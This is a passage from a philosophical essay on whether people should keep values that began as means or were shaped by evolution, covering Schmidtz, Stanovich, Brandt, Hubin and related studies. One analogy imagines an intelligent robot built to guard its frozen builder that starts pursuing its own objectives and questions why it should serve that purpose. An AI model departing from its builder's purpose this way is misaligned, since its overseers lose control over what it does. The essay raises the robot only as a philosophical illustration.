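Some of these proposals can be checked. If the banker finds good company on land and still longs for the sea, company wasn't the whole reason. But a determined critic could always suggest something else, such as the good feeling he gets from sailing. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz answers a similar argument from people who claim that all behaviour is self-interested. If they stretch self-interest to fit whatever anyone does, their claim no longer predicts anything. He adds that people get a good feeling from helping others only because they already care about those people. Likewise, the banker may enjoy being at sea so much only because he already cares about it.

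### Choosing an end because one needs ends

Mill and Allport describe changes that people mostly don't intend. Schmidtz asks whether someone could have a good reason to acquire a new end. His example is Kate, who as a teenager has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She decides surgery would give her the kind of career she wants, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery as an end in itself. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends.

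Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means to a career even if Kate chose it in order to have one. If she were pursuing surgery for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to continue. But once she has settled on a career, she no longer has to look for one, and she can go on caring about surgery. Similarly, Schmidtz says he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he couldn't want to write after he retired.

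The more serious worry is that Kate still has a broader aim, to have something to live for. Unlike choosing a career, this is never quite finished, so she might still be pursuing surgery as a means to it. Schmidtz responds with a story about her marriage. Kate once wanted to find someone to share her life with, and liked to say that there were lots of fish in the sea. She married, and then her husband died in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, she should now simply look for someone else. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular.

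This is the same test as cutting off the tap-turner's water. The case is imagined, but most people who have grieved would recognize it. It is more convincing about husbands than about careers. A surgeon who injured her hands might take up teaching and be content, and we might then suspect that she had mainly wanted absorbing work. Schmidtz needs only one believable case, because he wants to show that someone could rationally choose an end and then pursue it for its own sake, not that everyone's ends develop as Kate's do.

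Kate also differs from the miser, whose original reason has lapsed, because she got the career she wanted. If she began to care about surgery for itself as soon as she chose it, she may never have wanted it merely as a means. In that case, what she wanted as a means was to acquire an end, and surgery would not strictly be a former means. Schmidtz thinks she even has a reason to let her devotion outgrow its original purpose, because her work will give her more to live for if she cares about it for its own sake.

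### The fusion of means and ends

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* that an activity can come to feel like its own end when a person stops seeing the activity and its goal as separate, which they call means-ends fusion. They expect more fusion when the two have often occurred together, when each is uniquely connected with the other, when they seem similar, and when the goal quickly follows the activity. On this theory, whenever people are absorbed in what they are doing, they do something like treating a means as part of its end, which Moore thought absurd.

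The theory surprisingly predicts that paying people sooner will make them enjoy a task more. Woolley and Fishbach tested this in *It's about time*. In one experiment, people read an excerpt from a book and expected a bonus either immediately or a month later. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the reading more and were more likely to continue in their free time.

In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 87 students at a Chinese university, who read a passage from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Everyone received a basic payment. One group expected an extra 5 yuan right after the experiment, another three days later, and a third expected nothing extra. Before getting any money, the students rated their interest and enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.15 for the immediate bonus,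 4.41 for the delayed bonus and 3.77 for no bonus, although the difference between the last two could have been due to chance.

Perhaps the students were just pleased about the money and mistook this for an interest in the reading. To check, Liu and colleagues had 58 other students read one passage and then another three days later. By then, half had received their bonus and knew they would get nothing more, while the other half were about to be paid. If looking forward to money explained the earlier result, the second passage should have appealed more to the students still waiting for their bonus. But they gave it an average rating of 4.41, compared with 5.18 from those already paid. So some of the interest seems to have outlasted the reward, as it would have to if reading were becoming an end. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 29 students, the difference barely reached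 statistical significance (p = 0.048), and three days is a short time compared with a sailor's career.

It is also hard to define what counts as wanting something for itself. Feeling that an activity is its own end is some evidence of a basic desire, but a person can feel this while still depending on the reward. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, say that an employee immersed in pursuing a bonus probably experiences her work as an end in itself. But she might stop at once if her company cancelled the bonus, in which case her desire to do the work was derived in Hubin's sense, however absorbing she found it.

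### Means that stay means

Most means never become ends. People wash dishes every day for decades without growing fond of it, and many never come to love the jobs they do for pay. Schmidtz accepts that some people pursue their chosen career only for the money or to keep busy. Fishbach and Woolley describe a study of workers at a company that processed coupons. Among those with little interest in the work itself, the ones who strongly wanted to support their families processed more coupons.

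People may also give up an activity before it becomes an end. In January, Woolley and Fishbach asked people about their New Year's resolutions. Two months later, those who had enjoyed pursuing their resolutions were more likely to have kept them, while how important they thought the resolutions were made no clear difference. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* also lists a lack of intrinsic motivation among the reasons people abandon their goals. This suggests another reading of Allport's examples, in which the sailors who stayed at sea long enough to miss it later may have been the ones who liked it from their first voyage, while those who only wanted the wages may have left for other work. If so, the banker's love of the sea was partly there from the start, and he has forgotten how much he enjoyed sailing when he thought he was doing it for a living.

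Sometimes the change goes in the opposite direction. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised children a "Good Player Award" for drawing, which they already liked to do. Later, when there was no award to expect, these children drew much less. Fishbach and Woolley explain that the award gave drawing a second purpose and weakened its connection with the first, self-expression. They think wages rarely have this effect, because people expect to be paid for their work. But wages don't reliably make people love their work either. A clerk who has processed coupons for thirty years to support a family may stop when the youngest child leaves home and never miss the work.

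## The case for discarding values that served the genes

An evolved end was never based on a reason that could stop applying, so anyone who wants to discard it has to find some other fault with it. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that a desire can help spread a person's genes but be bad for the person. He thinks people should use their ability to reflect to identify such desires and override them.

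### Genes and their vehicles

Stanovich takes the terms "replicator" and "vehicle" from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Replicators, such as genes, copy themselves and pass on their structure more or less intact. Vehicles house replicators and interact with the world, and their success affects how many copies the replicators leave. Plants, animals and people are vehicles for genes.

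Stanovich argues that we don't copy ourselves, contrary to the common assumption that genes exist so that we can. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, a grandchild about a quarter, and a descendant in the fifth generation about one thirty-second. Queen Elizabeth II was a direct descendant of William the Conqueror, but Dawkins thinks she quite probably had none of his genes. A gene, however, can keep spreading long after its first carriers have died.

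Stanovich calls people "robots" and "survival machines" to disturb readers into examining their desires. He also writes about the "interests" and "goals" of genes, though genes have neither. His argument doesn't depend on these metaphors, only on the premise that selection favoured desires for their effect on the spread of genes, which may differ from their effect on the person's life.

In *Keith Stanovich* (2007), an interview on the podcast Point of Inquiry, Stanovich gives two reasons why the interests of genes and people differ. One is that selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it is good for the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that men who avoid fights have three surviving children on average. Among men who enjoy fighting, one in five dies childless and the rest have four children each. The fighters average 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 children, so the taste for fighting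 will spread even though it kills a fifth of the men who have it. The other reason is that people no longer live as their ancestors did. Quick emotional reactions can still help someone walking down a dark alley, but they are a poor guide to saving for retirement.

Selection could have produced a brain that can work against the spread of its own genes. Stanovich distinguishes between autonomous systems, which respond automatically to triggers, and an analytic system, which can reason about imagined situations. In her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore explains the difference with a Mars explorer. Signals take too long to reach Mars for engineers to steer the explorer from Earth, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to work out the details. In the same way, selection could favour flexible reasoning in animals that faced problems too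 varied for fixed responses. People can also use this reasoning to question the goals themselves, such as whether to eat the food they have found.

In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2001) summarize an earlier statement of the view, by Stanovich and Richard West, as saying that the main function of this kind of reasoning concerns normative rather than evolutionary rationality. This can't be quite right if "function" means evolutionary function, because reasoning presumably spread by helping our ancestors reproduce. But Stanovich needs only the weaker claim that people can now use it for their own purposes.

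### Sugar and contraception

The taste for sugar and fat evolved when food was scarce, but as the philosopher Sven Walter notes in his review of Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion*, we now live with doughnuts and burgers on every corner. Suppose a woman passes a bakery and the smell makes her crave a doughnut. She didn't choose the craving, but she knows something about diet, imagines her health in twenty years, and walks on because she wants to be healthy more than she wants the doughnut. On another day she might give in, so she could also follow Stanovich's suggestion to clear the sweets out of her fridge while she isn't hungry.

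The desire for a long and healthy life is probably an evolved end too, so one evolved end has overruled another, even though this looks like a victory over her genes. It is also unclear whether eating the doughnut would have helped to spread her genes, since she already has plenty of food. The craving is a problem because it harms her, and it would be just as bad if it had become common through genetic drift.

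Contraception is different. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa, in *Two-Track Minds* (2004), agrees with the Pope that condoms are against Nature, but adds that going against Nature is often what rationality is about. Couples who use contraception, however, haven't given up an evolved end. They still want and enjoy sex for its own sake, and prevent only pregnancy, the effect for which selection favoured that desire.

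So the dieter resists an evolved desire, while the couple satisfy one. If we had to reject every desire that served the genes, the couple ought to give up sex as well as pregnancy. Stanovich's view makes better sense of both cases, because in each people do what they want on balance, whatever happens to their genes.

### What condemns a desire

Stanovich doesn't condemn desires merely because they evolved. He tells Point of Inquiry that our ability to recognize faces evolved long ago and still works well. In a more recent interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he stands by the book's main arguments but stresses that the vast majority of automatic responses are highly rational. We should expect this if, as Prospect's *What drives the human* observes, what is good for a person is often good for their genes too. For example, people who die young usually leave fewer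 descendants.

Stanovich is just as suspicious of some desires that people learn. Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture, such as a belief or a tune, that spreads from one person to another. Stanovich points out that a meme can spread without being true or benefiting its host. A suicide bomber's beliefs are an extreme example, since they lead to the bomber's death and may still attract others. Sometimes the evolved response is better than the learned one. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping his friend Jim escape from slavery because he has absorbed the morality of the people around him. Blackmore reports that Stanovich wants Huck to follow his gut feelings of empathy and friendship.

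So a desire fails Stanovich's test if it conflicts with the person's interests, whether it came from genes or from culture. To apply the test, a person first asks whether acting on the desire would serve their goals, and then whether they want to have those goals. For the second step, Stanovich uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. In a passage from a later book, which *Stanovich on CEV* quotes at length, he imagines a smoker called John who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. John lacks what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration, because his desires at different levels conflict.

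Evolutionary history still gives us a reason to check whether a desire is good for us. If selection favoured the desire because it helped spread genes, the fact that nearly everyone has it doesn't show that it is good for them. A customer who learns that a salesman works on commission has a similar reason to look more closely at the sofa he recommends, though it may still be the best one in the shop.

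The difficulty is deciding what counts as a person's interests. Parental love is an evolved end for which people give up sleep, money and occasionally their lives. If a mother's interests are her health and comfort, her love for her child should be among the first values to discard. But if they include whatever she wants for its own sake and would still want after reflection, the child's welfare is one of her interests, and she gives up sleep to serve it.

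Stanovich usually seems to mean the second, because he describes rationality as achieving the person's goals. Yet his first advice on choosing memes is to avoid those that harm the vehicle. Taken strictly, this would rule out a firefighter's sense of duty as well as the bomber's beliefs. He may include it because a bomber might say on reflection that he wants to die for his cause. But Stanovich also recommends distrusting any meme that discourages people from examining it, as when a religion tells its followers not to question their faith. If the bomber's beliefs survived only because he never examined them, he hasn't reflected in the way the test requires.

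### Reproduction as the only true end

Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that a person's present goals are the right standard for judging rationality. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods developed for modern goals, such as producing scientific knowledge, because these are the wrong goals from an evolutionary perspective. Their objection may be fair if we want to know how well the mind solves the problems our ancestors faced. But a woman choosing a pension wants to know how to have enough money when she is old, and learning that her instincts suited life on the savannah won't help her with that.

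A bolder argument starts from Stanovich's premise and reaches the opposite conclusion, that reproduction may be a person's only true end. Suppose we want to help someone keep her real values and drop her mistakes. We have to decide which are which, and her craving for sugar could be either. We might ask what each value is for, keep those that aren't for anything further, and treat the others as means that she could replace with better ones. But if we ask what her taste for sugar, her wish for friends, or her love for her children is for, the answer always seems to be reproduction, because reproductive success determined which dispositions became common. Everything else she values would then be a means to reproduction.

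Hardly anyone who hears this argument decides to devote their life to spreading their genes. The argument is more persuasive as an objection to filtering. If filtering leaves only fitness, which the woman never cared about, it is a bad way to find out what she values.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025) make a similar-sounding claim in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They call self-persistence, defined as surviving long enough to replicate, the terminal goal of a biological agent. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and keeps its acidity within safe limits, and they call these instrumental goals because they serve self-persistence.

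But Hamidi and Deacon are trying to explain where goals come from, and they don't claim that anyone should adopt this one. They also describe it as a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and there is no fact about which does better. Such a goal would do little to help a young woman choose between medicine and music if she could live long enough to have children either way.

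Hamidi and Deacon trace an animal's rewards back to the conditions its body has to maintain, and those conditions back to natural selection. But selection needs something that can already maintain and replicate itself, so they go further back and look to thermodynamics to explain how such a thing could arise. If a person's true end were whatever lies furthest back in the explanation, it would lie somewhere in the physics of the first living things. Hamidi and Deacon don't suggest this. They say that evolution has no purposes, and that their minimal account of agency isn't enough to explain agency in humans.

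People may not need a single end to settle conflicts between their other ends. A man who gives up an evening with friends to earn more money may simply care about both and, this evening, care more about the money. And if he does measure both by something else, it isn't fitness. Suppose a clinic offered him forty children he would never meet in exchange for the two he is raising. He would be horrified, even though each child would carry half of his genes and the exchange would give him twenty times as many copies.

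If fitness were the father's true end, he would be making a mistake by refusing, but it is hard to say what the mistake would be. Someone who drives to a shop that has closed down is making a mistake because he won't get what he wanted. The father doesn't want copies of his genes, so we can't explain his mistake that way. We would need a further premise, such as that people ought to want whatever effect selection favoured their desires for, and biology doesn't provide one. The claim that fitness is what the desire was for describes which ancestors left descendants, and the father can accept it without gaining a reason to call the clinic.

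Even a designer's purpose might not give the thing designed a reason to serve it. Prospect describes someone who has their body frozen for 500 years and builds an intelligent robot to carry it around and keep it safe. The robot might start to pursue objectives of its own. It could understand its builder's purpose perfectly and still ask why it should sacrifice itself for a frozen body. Perhaps it would owe its builder something, but people can't owe anything to natural selection, which never intended anything.

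### Why side with the vehicle?

Stanovich needs a further premise too, because the biology doesn't show that a person's goals should come before the spread of genes. Blackmore accepts his account of genes, memes and vehicles, and she agrees that no inner self in the brain watches everything and makes the decisions. Her own book on memes ends with the words "there is no one to rebel". But she asks why rational reform should side with the vehicle, when one could just as rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or the long-term survival of human genes, or great science and literature.

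Blackmore says that the vehicle has an agenda of its own, which is to survive and to be happy and fulfilled. She objects that having an agenda doesn't give the vehicle priority over everything else.

When Point of Inquiry's interviewer asks who the robot is if there is no "I", Stanovich answers with a comparison from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors whose boat has rotten planks would do best to bring it ashore, but if they can't, they can stand on some planks while they replace others. In the same way, people can use the desires they think are good to evaluate the rest, and later evaluate the ones they started with. This may fail, because the desires they start with may be bad.

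This answers part of Blackmore's objection. Reflection doesn't require an inner self, only a person in the ordinary sense, with desires that can conflict and some ability to notice when they do. And if Blackmore decides that the ecosystem matters more than she does, she has done so by reflecting on what she cares about, as Stanovich recommends. But she is right that reflection doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will come first. Someone might reflect carefully and decide that they most want to have as many descendants as possible. Stanovich could warn them that the desire may make them miserable. If they already knew that and still wanted the descendants, he couldn't object just because their genes would benefit too.

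### Standards that also evolved

The desires that people use to criticize other desires also have evolutionary histories. In his review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Tom Clark suggests that even the desire for autonomy might be inherited. Ancestors who insisted on going their own way may have become leaders and won more status, resources and chances to reproduce. Western culture also praises independence. Genes and memes might therefore have produced the rebellion against them.

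This would be a devastating objection to anyone who thought that an evolved origin was enough to condemn a desire. They would have to discard the desire for autonomy along with the craving for sugar, and whatever else remained, they would have lost their reason for rebelling. Stanovich isn't committed to that. On his view, the woman outside the bakery can reject the doughnut because she wants to be healthy, even if her desire for health evolved too. (Evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of moral beliefs to cast doubt on them, are about whether those beliefs are true and not about which desires to keep.)

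Clark thinks Stanovich would also be untroubled because the project of examining oneself matters more than reaching a final answer. We can question our desire to question things even though we never chose it. This is reasonable, but it makes the outcome less certain. If independence once brought people status, someone might now reject good advice merely because it came from somebody else. They could discover this only by using another standard, such as whether ignoring advice has made their life better, and that standard could be faulty too.

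Stanovich accepts this. He criticizes philosophers who treat a person's highest-order desire as the true self, because a higher-order desire can be a harmful meme. If John, a smoker, reflects on his wish to stop wanting cigarettes and endorses it, he has more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he finds that he cares more about smoking than about living up to that wish, the wish might fade. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Rebelling against our genes* (2007) praises Stanovich's book for explaining why there is no easy rule for choosing between a desire for sugar and a desire not to have that desire. A woman who dislikes her craving for cake might work to get rid of it, or she might realize that she dislikes it only because thinness is in fashion, and eat the cake. The craving has the same evolutionary history either way, so she will have to decide on other grounds.

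## The case for discarding former means

The miser once had a reason for wanting money, and the reason has gone. Nobody can say the same about a mother's love for her child, so this complaint applies to former means and leaves evolved ends alone. In the miser's case the argument runs as follows:

1. At twenty-five, the miser wanted money because he believed it would buy him a house and an easier old age.
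2. That reason has lapsed. He has the house, he can afford any old age he likes, and he wants nothing else that money could buy.
3. He still wants more money.
4. People who want something for a reason should stop wanting it when the reason no longer holds.
5. So the miser should stop wanting more money, by a standard that he held himself.

Sometimes the reason for wanting something was mistaken from the start. Suppose a professor has wanted to teach at Harvard since he was a boy, because he believed that nothing less would make his father proud. At fifty he learns that his father would have been just as proud if he taught at any other college. He still wants to teach at Harvard, and would want to even if his father never heard about it.

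The argument doesn't apply to parental love. No mother came to love her children as a way to spread her genes, so she has no earlier reason of that kind that could lapse or prove mistaken. A critic could still say that her love makes her life worse, but that is Stanovich's objection, and it would apply to any desire, whatever its history.

### Does a desire need its old reason?

Step 4 is easy to accept for beliefs. A woman who believes a shop closes on Mondays, because she once saw a sign in the window, should become less sure when she learns that the sign is ten years old. The step also works for derived desires, such as wanting the car keys in order to drive to the supermarket. But the miser's desire stopped depending on his plans for the money long ago, and it isn't clear that a basic desire needs a reason.

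Hubin considers a woman, Scarlet, who wants to keep a saucer of mud with her always, for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Norman, who took the example from Elizabeth Anscombe, had called such a desire unintelligible and irrational unless the person could say what was desirable about the mud. Hubin grants that we might not understand Scarlet very well. If she said the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of it, we would understand her better. But he thinks she has a reason to hold the saucer whether or not anyone sympathizes. The desire to avoid pain rests on no further reason either, and it seems less strange only because nearly everyone has it.

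The miser is in Scarlet's position. He can't say what he wants the money for, but the mother can't say what she wants her child's happiness for either. Someone defending step 4 could reply that the miser used to have an answer. That is true, but it doesn't yet explain why a desire that has lost its reason is worse than one that never had a reason.

Perhaps the explanation is that the miser, as a young man, not only wanted money for a house but also thought money was worth having only for what it buys. If he still thinks so at seventy, he is spending his days on something he considers pointless, and he has good reason to be unhappy about it. But if he has changed his mind, it is hard to see why the opinion he held at twenty-five should override his present one. If it did, Allport's student, who picked a course for its convenient hour and fell in love with the subject, would have to drop it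 when the timetable changed, and Schmidtz's Kate would have to lose interest in surgery once she had settled on a career. So the earlier standard seems to count against a desire only if the person still accepts it, and in that case much of the objection comes from their present view of the desire.

A person can also gain new reasons for an old desire. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, points out that a belief that began in prejudice becomes rational if evidence later supports it. He thinks something similar can happen to desires. The professor might discover that Harvard has the best archive in his field, which would give him a new reason for his desire even though his boyhood reason was mistaken.

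People sometimes even plan for a desire to outlast its purpose. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is easily distracted at work and wishes he wanted to work while he is there. He undergoes conditioning, and his new motivation lasts at least for a time after the conditioning ends. Most people would probably call the new desire authentic. Suppose Hansel then inherits a fortune and no longer needs the job. Under Step 4, he should stop wanting to work, but he might be delighted to find that he still enjoys it.

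### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt wanted to criticize basic desires using only facts and logic, without relying on what a person used to think. He set out his method, cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person tests a desire by repeatedly going over the relevant information, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time", without a therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded anything that might bring in somebody's values along with the facts. Nobody may praise or scold the person, offer rewards, threaten punishment, rely on their own prestige or artificially induce relaxation.

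A desire is irrational, in Brandt's sense, if it would not survive this process. Every other desire is rational, but only in the sense that having it is not irrational. People who lack a rational desire may not be making a mistake.

To test his wish, the professor would picture the conversation in which his father told him that any college would have done. He would picture the meetings he would attend at Harvard, the house he could afford there, and the friends he would leave behind. He would do this many times, at moments when the wish was strong enough for the facts to affect it. If he then stopped wanting to go, the wish was irrational; otherwise, it was rational.

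Brandt was concerned with desires that would persist even if the person wasn't thinking about consequences at all, and former means are desires of this kind. It may seem odd that facts could affect them. Telling the professor about his father corrects a belief on which his wish no longer depends. Brandt's answer came from the psychology of learning, which Adrian Piper sets out in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Like Mill, Brandt thought that people come to like something neutral when it keeps accompanying something pleasant. They come to avoid something pleasant when the thought of it keeps accompanying something unpleasant. Once they like a thing, they also like things that resemble it, and the closer the resemblance, the more they like them.

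People can unlearn what they have learned in these ways. One method is counterconditioning, which replaces the pleasant association with an unpleasant one. The professor might come to associate Harvard with the misery of moving house. Another is inhibition, in which the pairing stops. If he often thinks about Harvard without then thinking of his father's pride, Harvard should gradually lose its appeal, as the light did for rats when no food came after it. The third, which Piper considers the most important for Brandt's argument, is discrimination. The professor reminds himself of the differences between things he has been treating as alike, such as a job at one university and the approval of a parent.

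Piper gives two examples of desires that discrimination might change. Someone who was fed condensed milk as a baby might associate it so strongly with being cared for that they crave it as an adult and neglect their friends. Someone whose parents punished them for playing might grow up unable to relax or enjoy a joke. To loosen these childhood associations, the first person has to learn that comfort doesn't come only from condensed milk, and the second that play no longer leads to punishment.

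### Four faulty origins

Brandt described four kinds of origin that make a desire suspect. In the first, the desire depends on a false belief. Piper imagines someone who wants to become a stockbroker because their parents want them to be financially secure for life. They then discover that their parents care more about their child's happiness, and don't think it requires so much money.

Advertising and cultural prejudice can also give people desires and aversions that have little to do with experience. A young man might look down on carpentry because people around him do, although he would enjoy it if he tried it. People also generalize from untypical examples, as when a girl who was bitten by one dog avoids all dogs. The last origin is severe deprivation early in life. A childhood of poverty may leave someone with a drive to accumulate wealth, and a childhood of neglect with a drive to be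 noticed.

The professor's wish to go to Harvard began with a false belief, so it belongs in the first group. The miser's love of money doesn't clearly fit any group. He believed at twenty-five that money would buy a house, and it did. Nobody misled him, he didn't generalize from an odd case, and as far as we know he was never especially poor. His reason was good but no longer applies, which is not a fault in how the desire began. Brandt's list therefore covers mistaken reasons better than it covers good reasons that have lapsed.

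### Desires that survive the facts

The list only suggests which desires are likely to fail. The test rules out a former means only if facts would weaken the desire for it. Brandt accepted the surprising consequence that some desires are rational by his definition because people learned them so firmly when young that they cannot be extinguished.

Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He describes an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends and still can't stop drinking. If no amount of vivid reflection would change this man's desire to drink, Brandt has to call the desire rational. One could insist that the alcoholic hasn't really taken in the facts, but Sennett replies that this either is speculation or assumes what it is supposed to prove.

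Piper attributes the problem to Brandt's view that information is relevant to a desire only if it affects that desire. Suppose someone who longs for alcoholic oblivion reads in a medical journal what drink does to the liver, and the longing doesn't change. On Brandt's account, the information is irrelevant, however important it seems to everyone else. If no information would change the longing, then none is relevant, and the longing passes Brandt's test.

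Brandt's test gives almost the reverse of the results that the lapsed-reason argument calls for. A man whose interest in money fades once he notices he has enough was never likely to become a miser. A man who has known for thirty years that he will never spend his money, and still wants it as much as ever, is the clearest case of someone whose desire has outlived its reason, yet his desire is the most likely to pass the test.

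The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, suggested strengthening Brandt's treatment by using more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But we would then need to know which desires were mistaken before applying the test that was supposed to identify them. Sennett suggests having three categories instead of two. Desires that facts would weaken would be irrational, desires that facts would create or strengthen would be rational, and desires that facts would leave unchanged would be neither. This seems to describe the miser better, but it also means that the test gives no grounds for calling his desire irrational.

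### Does knowing the origin help?

Piper doubts Brandt's expectation that the miser would lose his love of money if he thought hard enough about how it began. A rich woman who reflects on her childhood poverty may feel proud of how far she has come, and want her wealthy life all the more. Or the desire may have become so much a part of her character that nothing will remove it. Piper thinks Brandt would need to explain how information that people repeat to themselves becomes connected with their emotions, desires and memories, because people can know something well without it affecting what they do.

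This is an empirical doubt, and the answer probably differs from one desire to another. A fear of dogs often weakens when someone meets enough friendly dogs, but that involves exposure to dogs as well as facts about them. Successes in the clinic don't show that facts alone are enough either. As Sennett notes, many of the therapies Brandt drew on combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because people are more receptive when they are relaxed. Brandt assumed that the information would still work without the relaxation.

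Brandt himself noticed the opposite danger, that reflection would destroy too much. If a desire were irrational whenever repeated reminders of how it arose could conceivably weaken it, then a liking for Christmas carols would be irrational, and so would affection for one's mother. A baby may first become fond of its mother partly because she brings food and warmth. An adult who kept reminding himself that his mother and those comforts are different things might conceivably love her a little less.

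Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that such reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that this changes nothing, because "would" already refers to imagined situations, where we can conceive of any desire fading. If Brandt had said "will" instead, she argues, his definition would have described what actually happens, but he would have had to wait and see what happened to each desire, so he couldn't have argued in advance, as he needed to, that benevolent desires are rational. Her objection to "would" seems too strong. A bridge could conceivably collapse under a lorry, but engineers can have good evidence that it wouldn't. But we often lack this kind of evidence about desires. Nobody has put most people's love for their mothers through the procedure, so Brandt's definition doesn't tell us whether that love would pass.

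### What would survive and what should

Hubin has a more basic objection, which would hold even if we could predict exactly which desires would fade. He starts with a case that seems to favour Brandt. In it, a friend who wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market plans to buy shares in Megamotors. Hubin knows that the shares are about to crash. Her desire to buy them wouldn't survive this information, and he should obviously advise her not to.

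But the advice is good because she wants to make money and Megamotors shares will lose it, not because her desire would fade. Even if some quirk of her brain kept her wanting the shares after she heard about the crash, buying them would still be a bad way to make money, and Hubin's advice would be the same.

In other cases, the facts would make a desire fade even though nothing is wrong with it. Suppose you want to spend your life with someone, but would stop wanting this if you knew every thought that person had ever had. Since you will never know all those thoughts, Hubin sees no reason for you to leave. Or suppose he wants tripe for dinner, and vivid reflection on where tripe comes from would put him off. He may still have good reason to eat it tonight. The first desire would fade because you are insecure and the second because he is squeamish, and neither weakness discredits the desire.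 Even if thinking vividly about the facts set off a chemical reaction in the brain that left a person unable to want anything, nobody would conclude that all their desires had been irrational.

Hubin concludes that the important question is whether a desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. Piper describes a similar reading of Brandt's test, on which the facts help a person recognize which of their desires are rational, and those desires survive because the person has recognized them as rational. Brandt chose the other reading, on which survival for any reason makes a desire rational. He had a motive for this, since the first reading needs an independent account of what makes a desire rational, and he was trying to provide one.

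The lapsed-reason argument needs a basis for saying that the miser's love of money shouldn't survive, even though it would, and Hubin's "should" doesn't provide one. In the Megamotors case, the "should" comes from another desire that the investor still has. She wants the shares entirely for the sake of making money, so she ought to stop wanting them if they won't make any. The miser no longer wants money for the sake of anything, so no present desire behind his love of money gives him a reason to give it up. The comforts he wanted at twenty-five don't give him one either, because he already has them.

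We can still criticize the miser. Hubin defends a view, which he bases on David Hume's, that people can have good reason to get rid of a basic desire because of its effects on their other desires. Someone who loves watching the late show may be too tired to do things that matter more to them. If the miser also wants his children to visit, and they stay away because he argues with them over every penny, he has a reason to care less about money. But he would have the same reason if he had been born loving money. And until he changes, his love of money gives him some reason to save.

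Brandt argued that most people care about having rational desires, though he didn't claim that everyone must. They find it uncomfortable to have desires that conflict with what they know, and irrational desires tend to leave them worse off. According to Hubin, Brandt admitted that the argument "doesn't work" for someone who is uninterested in happiness or in avoiding such discomfort. The professor may well be embarrassed that he still longs for Harvard because of a misunderstanding with his father. If so, he has a reason to try to get rid of the longing. A colleague with the same history who finds it funny has less reason to try.

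### Can the test replace the word "good"?

Brandt also proposed that people could talk about what is "rationally desired" instead of what is "good" without losing any identifiable point they now use "good" to make. Whether hoarding money is good for the miser would then become a question for psychologists, who would have to work out whether his desire would survive Brandt's test.

Sennett asks what Brandt means by an identifiable point. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral language prescribes as well as describes. If a daughter tells the miser that he is leading a bad life, she is urging him to live differently, which she wouldn't be doing if she only predicted that his desire would fade after a month of reflection. Brandt could say that such urging isn't an identifiable point, but then his claim would be true only because he had left out whatever he couldn't translate.

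The philosopher David Velleman raised a different objection to the redefinition. The same facts can be represented in different ways, such as in words or pictures, and a person's desires may depend on which they use. The miser could study a table of his savings and spending, or he could imagine his own funeral with two people in the chapel. Both might be accurate, but imagining the funeral is much more likely to change him. To say which representation is ideal, Brandt would need a view about how people ought to think about their lives, and his definition was supposed to avoid relying on such views.

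The requirement of repetition raises a similar worry. Someone who learns that a shop sign is out of date has a reason to change her mind without repeating the fact fifty times. If the professor has to repeat a fact before his desire changes, the process may be more like training than reasoning. Sennett adds that drugs and ordinary conditioning can change desires too, and nobody thinks this shows that the desires were irrational. Piper likewise argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation and has at best distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, though that distinction might still be useful to the man who craves condensed milk.

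Piper is more forgiving about the values in Brandt's definition. She says that it favours self-scrutiny and analysis over spontaneity and feeling, but that people can't have a rational discussion without valuing such things to some degree. This seems right about discussion in general, but it doesn't help us choose between the table and the funeral, because someone who values self-scrutiny could use either.

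### Holding a value more loosely

A person who suspects that a value began as a means can take a middle course between keeping it unchanged and discarding it. The blogger Peter McCluskey does this in *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), where he considers which of his values he wants to see continue into the distant future. He cares how much his descendants will resemble him, and he counts both AIs and uploads (copies of human minds running on computers) as possible descendants. But he isn't sure whether he wants this resemblance for its own sake or as a means to something else.

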